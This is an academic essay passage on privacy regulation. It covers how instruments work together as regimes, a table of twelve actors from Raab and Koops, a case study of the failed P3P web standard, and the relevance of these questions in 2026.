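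Howlett and colleagues accept that the theory may need refining, above all for platforms that do several jobs at once and for machine-learning systems that keep changing after a government adopts them. Margetts described an early form of the first problem in 2007 as detectors "doubling up as effectors". For example, a health ministry can learn which hospitals are doing badly from a website where patients review them, and the same reviews steer patients away from those hospitals.

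## Instruments as a system, and the people who make and use them

Raab and De Hert's first step beyond Lessig and Hood was to study instruments in combination. Raab and Koops cite the chapter for this "ensemble" of instruments. A single tool can serve two purposes, as a website of hospital reviews does, but more often several tools serve one purpose, and how well each works depends on the others.

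The second step is to study who shapes the instruments and who uses them, where, when and with what power. It is uncertain how much of this the chapter covers. The working paper has "policy actors" in its title, so Raab and De Hert clearly had the subject in mind. But Raab and Koops, who develop the argument, cite the chapter only for the first step, then introduce the "who" of privacy protection as a "further dimension".

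### From a toolbox to a regime

The first step, treating instruments as a system, predates the chapter. Bennett and Raab recalled in 2018 that they had found the toolbox "a rather inappropriate metaphor" when they wrote *The Governance of Privacy*. Tools in a toolbox work independently, but privacy instruments can help or hinder each other. Bennett and Raab therefore treated them as parts of "privacy regimes", which also include policy makers, regulators, the organisations that hold data, the people the data describe, technology developers and advocacy groups.

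Some instruments support each other. Bennett and Raab advised organisations to build up their self-regulation in stages by making a public commitment, turning it into a code, getting a standards body to certify it and then obtaining a seal. The EU-US Privacy Shield, in force from 2016 to 2020, combined voluntary commitments with public enforcement. American companies could choose whether to join, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could take action against those that joined and broke their commitments.

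One instrument can also substitute for another. In the early 2000s many North American businesses promoted codes of practice as an alternative to privacy legislation. Bennett and Raab found that by 2018 codes mostly served to implement legislation, so a code's role could change without any change in its wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 encourages such codes.

Instruments may even undermine each other. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group runs a scheme in which companies certify that they follow common rules for sending personal data across borders. Bennett and Raab report that critics suspect the scheme of weakening the EU's stricter legal standards. If the critics are right, it is a mistake to count the scheme as an additional protection.

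Lessig had already asked regulators to find an optimal mix and warned that constraints can conflict. Policy scholars have also long studied how governments arrange tools into "mixes, packages, or portfolios", as Howlett and colleagues put it. The idea of an ensemble is therefore only a modest advance. But in Lessig's account a regulator chooses the mix, whereas Raab and Koops describe "path-dependent patchworks" that many bodies have built up since the 1970s without anyone choosing the whole. Raab calls privacy protection an emerging "system" to emphasise the relationships among its legal, organisational, personal and governmental elements. He wants a theory that explains how people use the instruments and with what effect.

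### Who, where, when and with what power

Raab and Koops argue that one cannot understand instruments without understanding the actors who come together "to shape the tools, use them, or avoid them". This extends the analysis beyond Hood's government-centred view to include the active regulatees Murray describes.

Companies often try to shape the rules they will have to follow. Leenes cites Google, whose head of self-driving cars urged Congress in 2016 to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single national framework, and Uber, which supported state regulation of ride services. He writes that such companies want regulation "in a manner that is to their advantage". The resulting statutes count as law on Lessig's list, regardless of who asked for them.

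Where regulation happens matters because influence crosses borders in several directions. The German state of Hesse set up the first data protection regime around 1970. International principles followed in 1980 and 1981 and shaped many national laws. National practice then influenced the EU's 1995 directive. Raab and Koops think "levels" of government is too tidy a term, because much of the activity takes place in looser networks, such as the annual meeting of the world's privacy commissioners.

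How successful an instrument seems can depend on when it is assessed. In 2006 the European Court of Justice annulled, on procedural grounds, an agreement under which airlines gave passengers' data to the United States. The EU then negotiated a new agreement that Raab and Koops consider even worse for privacy. Someone assessing the judgment before the new agreement would have counted it as a success.

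Raab and Koops also call power a "crucial dimension", but they analyse it less. They rely mainly on a table of twelve actors and their responsibilities, in which a consumer and a legislature get one row each.

### Twelve actors and their record

The table below combines that list with the judgments Raab and Koops made about each actor in 2009.

| Actor | Responsibility | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution-makers | Establish a right to privacy | A good basis, but with broad exceptions |
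| Legislatures | Pass data protection acts and make other laws compatible with privacy | Many data protection acts, but a current tendency to attack privacy more than protect it |
| Data protection authorities | Supervise, enforce, encourage good practice, raise awareness | Diligent, but often short of staff, money and powers |
| Courts | Decide cases about privacy breaches | Not a significant or consistent protector |
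| Government departments; private companies | Comply and train staff | Mostly acceptable, though a few offenders probably cause most of the threats |
| Activist organisations | Campaign, propose rules, raise awareness | Tireless, but mostly poor |
| Academics | Explain privacy and spot long-term developments | Useful insights that seldom get through to politicians or the public |
| Journalists | Highlight issues and explain policies | Mixed, with some improvement in the quality press |
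| Consumers; citizens | Protect their own privacy and complain | Little knowledge of the threats and less regard for privacy than before |
| Technology developers | Build privacy-enhancing technologies and educate IT staff | Little effort, since few people think it is their job |

Raab and Koops warn that the entries in the last column are "indicative best-guesses", sometimes no more than conventional wisdom. They had no systematic research to rely on, doubted that any existed, and did not tie their judgments to a particular country. The entries are therefore hypotheses about the state of privacy protection in 2009.

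Their explanations are more useful than their verdicts because they show how the actors affect one another. Authorities perform poorly partly because legislatures gave them too little money and power. Courts seldom impose serious penalties, so people have little reason to sue and few cases reach them. Citizens cannot defend themselves against technologies they have never heard of, while developers leave privacy for "society" to sort out once a product is on the market. In each case, a reform aimed at one actor could fail because of another.

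Raab and Koops fear that with so many actors sharing the work, each will play down its own role. They would like governments to coordinate the other actors, pay for more of the work and champion privacy, but they do not expect this to happen. Their remedy is also awkward because it depends on some of the actors they criticise most.

### A web standard that few had reason to follow

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is a good test case for these questions. Raab and Koops mention it in part of a sentence, as a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that had not been very successful. The analysis that follows comes neither from them nor from Raab and De Hert's chapter.

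P3P let a website publish its privacy policy in a form browsers could read. The site used a fixed vocabulary to state what data it collected, why, and who would receive them. Users set their preferences once, and the browser compared them with each site's policy. It could then warn the user or block a cookie. The W3C adopted the standard in 2002 and retired it in 2018.

P3P needed a great deal of cooperation, although it looks like architecture on Lessig's list and architecture should work without anyone's cooperation once it is in place. People from companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote it at the W3C, which could recommend a standard but not impose one. Websites had to translate their policies into the new format, and browser makers had to build software to read them. Neither had much reason to start before the other. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*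 argues that institutions respond differently to social, political, economic and legal influences, and that the code they produce reflects this. A consortium that relies on voluntary adoption is likely to produce something companies can ignore.

Microsoft did give websites a reason to take part. From 2001 its Internet Explorer 6 browser blocked some cookies by default unless the site sent a short, coded version of its privacy policy. But the browser could not check whether the code was accurate. Instead of this code, Google's sites sent text stating that it was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer ignored words it did not recognise, so the cookies got through.

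Legislatures could have made the standard compulsory. The US E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies, but it did not require companies to do so. A consumer protection agency could also have treated a false code as a deceptive statement, which would have given companies a reason to be accurate.

P3P was a disclosure scheme with voluntary participants and hardly anyone checking what they disclosed. The label "architecture" obscures this by grouping P3P with things like locked doors. Lessig's framework does suggest a remedy, since a statute could have backed the standard, as in his proposal for a "kids mode". It is less helpful in explaining why no legislature passed such a statute, or why a company would rather get around the standard than follow it. Explaining those choices requires looking at the interests involved, including those of advertisers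 who depended on cookies.

The vocabulary was also complicated, and few people change their browser settings, which may also explain the failure. In hindsight, one can blame some actor for almost any failure, so a single case cannot show that someone asking these questions would have predicted this one. If the W3C had asked them in 2002, it would at least have known what to worry about.

### Familiar instruments with new purposes

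The number of countries with general privacy laws rose from about 43 in the mid-2000s to 120 by the end of 2016. The types of instrument remained stable, but Bennett and Raab identified four shifts in the reasons for using them. Accountability now meant that an organisation should be able to show how it looks after data. Risk analysis meant working out which uses of data could do harm and how to prevent it. Ethics added concerns, such as human dignity, that go beyond obeying the law. Finally, scholars increasingly argued that privacy has value for groups and democracy as well as for individuals, although this had influenced lawmakers less.

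A change of purpose can change the instrument. Bennett and Raab give the example of an organisation's code of practice, which may be a tool of accountability, a way to reduce risk or a means of making employees think about ethics. Although all three are the same type of instrument, one would expect the first to produce records for a regulator, the second a ranking of databases by danger and the third a training course. Similarly, a country may pass a data protection law to satisfy trading partners, to make government computer projects acceptable or to protect its citizens, and Bennett and Raab expect the law to operate differently in each case.

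A classification by type will miss such differences. Bennett and Raab admit that their book was "insensitive" to questions of justification. Adding an instrument's purpose to the classification may not be reliable, because people often support the same measure for different reasons, and the reason they give in public may not be the real one. It would probably be safer to record what the people using the instrument do with it.

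The finding of stability is also weaker than it looks, because almost any invention fits a category as broad as "technical instruments". Bennett and Raab report that the line between regulation and self-regulation had become "extraordinarily difficult to draw", so two of their four types had partly merged, even though the labels could still be used.

### Is the fuller analysis worth the trouble?

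An analysis of instruments, actors, places, timing and power is harder to remember than a list of four. The model in Leenes's Tilburg course, which takes students through many perspectives and tools, "proved demanding for students with legal training", which is partly why they now play the card game. Short lists remain popular. Yeung and Ranchordás (2024) sort tools into command, competition, communication, consensus and code in their textbook chapter *Regulatory Modalities, Instruments and Techniques*.

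The two approaches can be combined. A short list is good for finding options, and the questions about actors are most useful once only a few options remain. The P3P case needed only four of these questions: who wrote it, who had to adopt it, who could have required it and who stood to lose. Leenes's game leaves out some of these actors because every team plays the European Commission. Students would learn more about resistance if one team played Uber.

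Effectiveness is a harder problem, and Raab and Koops accept that the effect of privacy regulation "defies attempts at measurement and evaluation". People disagree about the criteria, which may not be fair to countries with different histories and institutions. Bennett and Raab had written in their book that general statements about effectiveness come more from advocacy than from detached analysis. Lessig and Hood offer no measure either, but a richer description of the tools can give readers the false impression that they know which ones work.

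Parts of a regime are easier to evaluate than the whole. Researchers could have compared websites' P3P codes with what the sites actually did, and anyone can count an authority's staff or fines. Bennett and Raab had divided the work of data protection authorities into seven roles: ombudsman, auditor, consultant, educator, negotiator, policy adviser and enforcer. In 2007 and 2008 the authorities used this list as the basis for an internal self-assessment. The classification therefore had some practical use, although self-assessment cannot establish whether anyone's privacy improved.

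The other worry is that nearly all of this evidence comes from privacy, a field with an unusual number of specialised commissioners and international meetings. The twelve actors would not suit every technology. A table for embryo research, for example, would need to include clinics, patients and ethics committees.

The questions themselves seem to apply better to other cases. Leenes, following Braden Allenby, recounts how nineteenth-century Prussia paid for railways that made no commercial sense but had military value, and how even commercial freight cars were designed to be able to carry soldiers and horses. The network later moved 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the front against Austria, which did not expect it. The freight cars are architecture in Lessig's sense, but their design is puzzling until one asks who wanted it and why. This is only one example, and a powerful state with a clear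 aim is easy to identify.

### The same questions in 2026

Near the start of *Regulating the new*, Leenes lists the questions the book addresses, including "by whom" to regulate as well as why, when, what and how. A footnote there cites the whole 2008 collection as an example of the phrase "regulating technology". The footnote accompanies a passage by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who would rather ask how existing law and regulation should adjust when technology changes what people can do. Raab and De Hert's title uses the older phrase, but studying an instrument as part of an existing regime fits Bennett Moses's question well.

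*Lex Reformatica (2026)* makes a related point in calling for critical study of how public and private regulation interact. It draws on Julie Cohen's comparison of Lessig with Joel Reidenberg, who wrote about "Lex Informatica". Reidenberg focused on building regulatory authority into the development of technology, while Lessig paid more attention to how norms and markets influence design. According to *Lex Reformatica*, private regulation such as content moderation spread across the internet over thirty years, while public regulation largely receded until recently. Raab and Koops warned in 2009 that people who study governance this broadly can lose sight of the state, which is sometimes still the most important actor.
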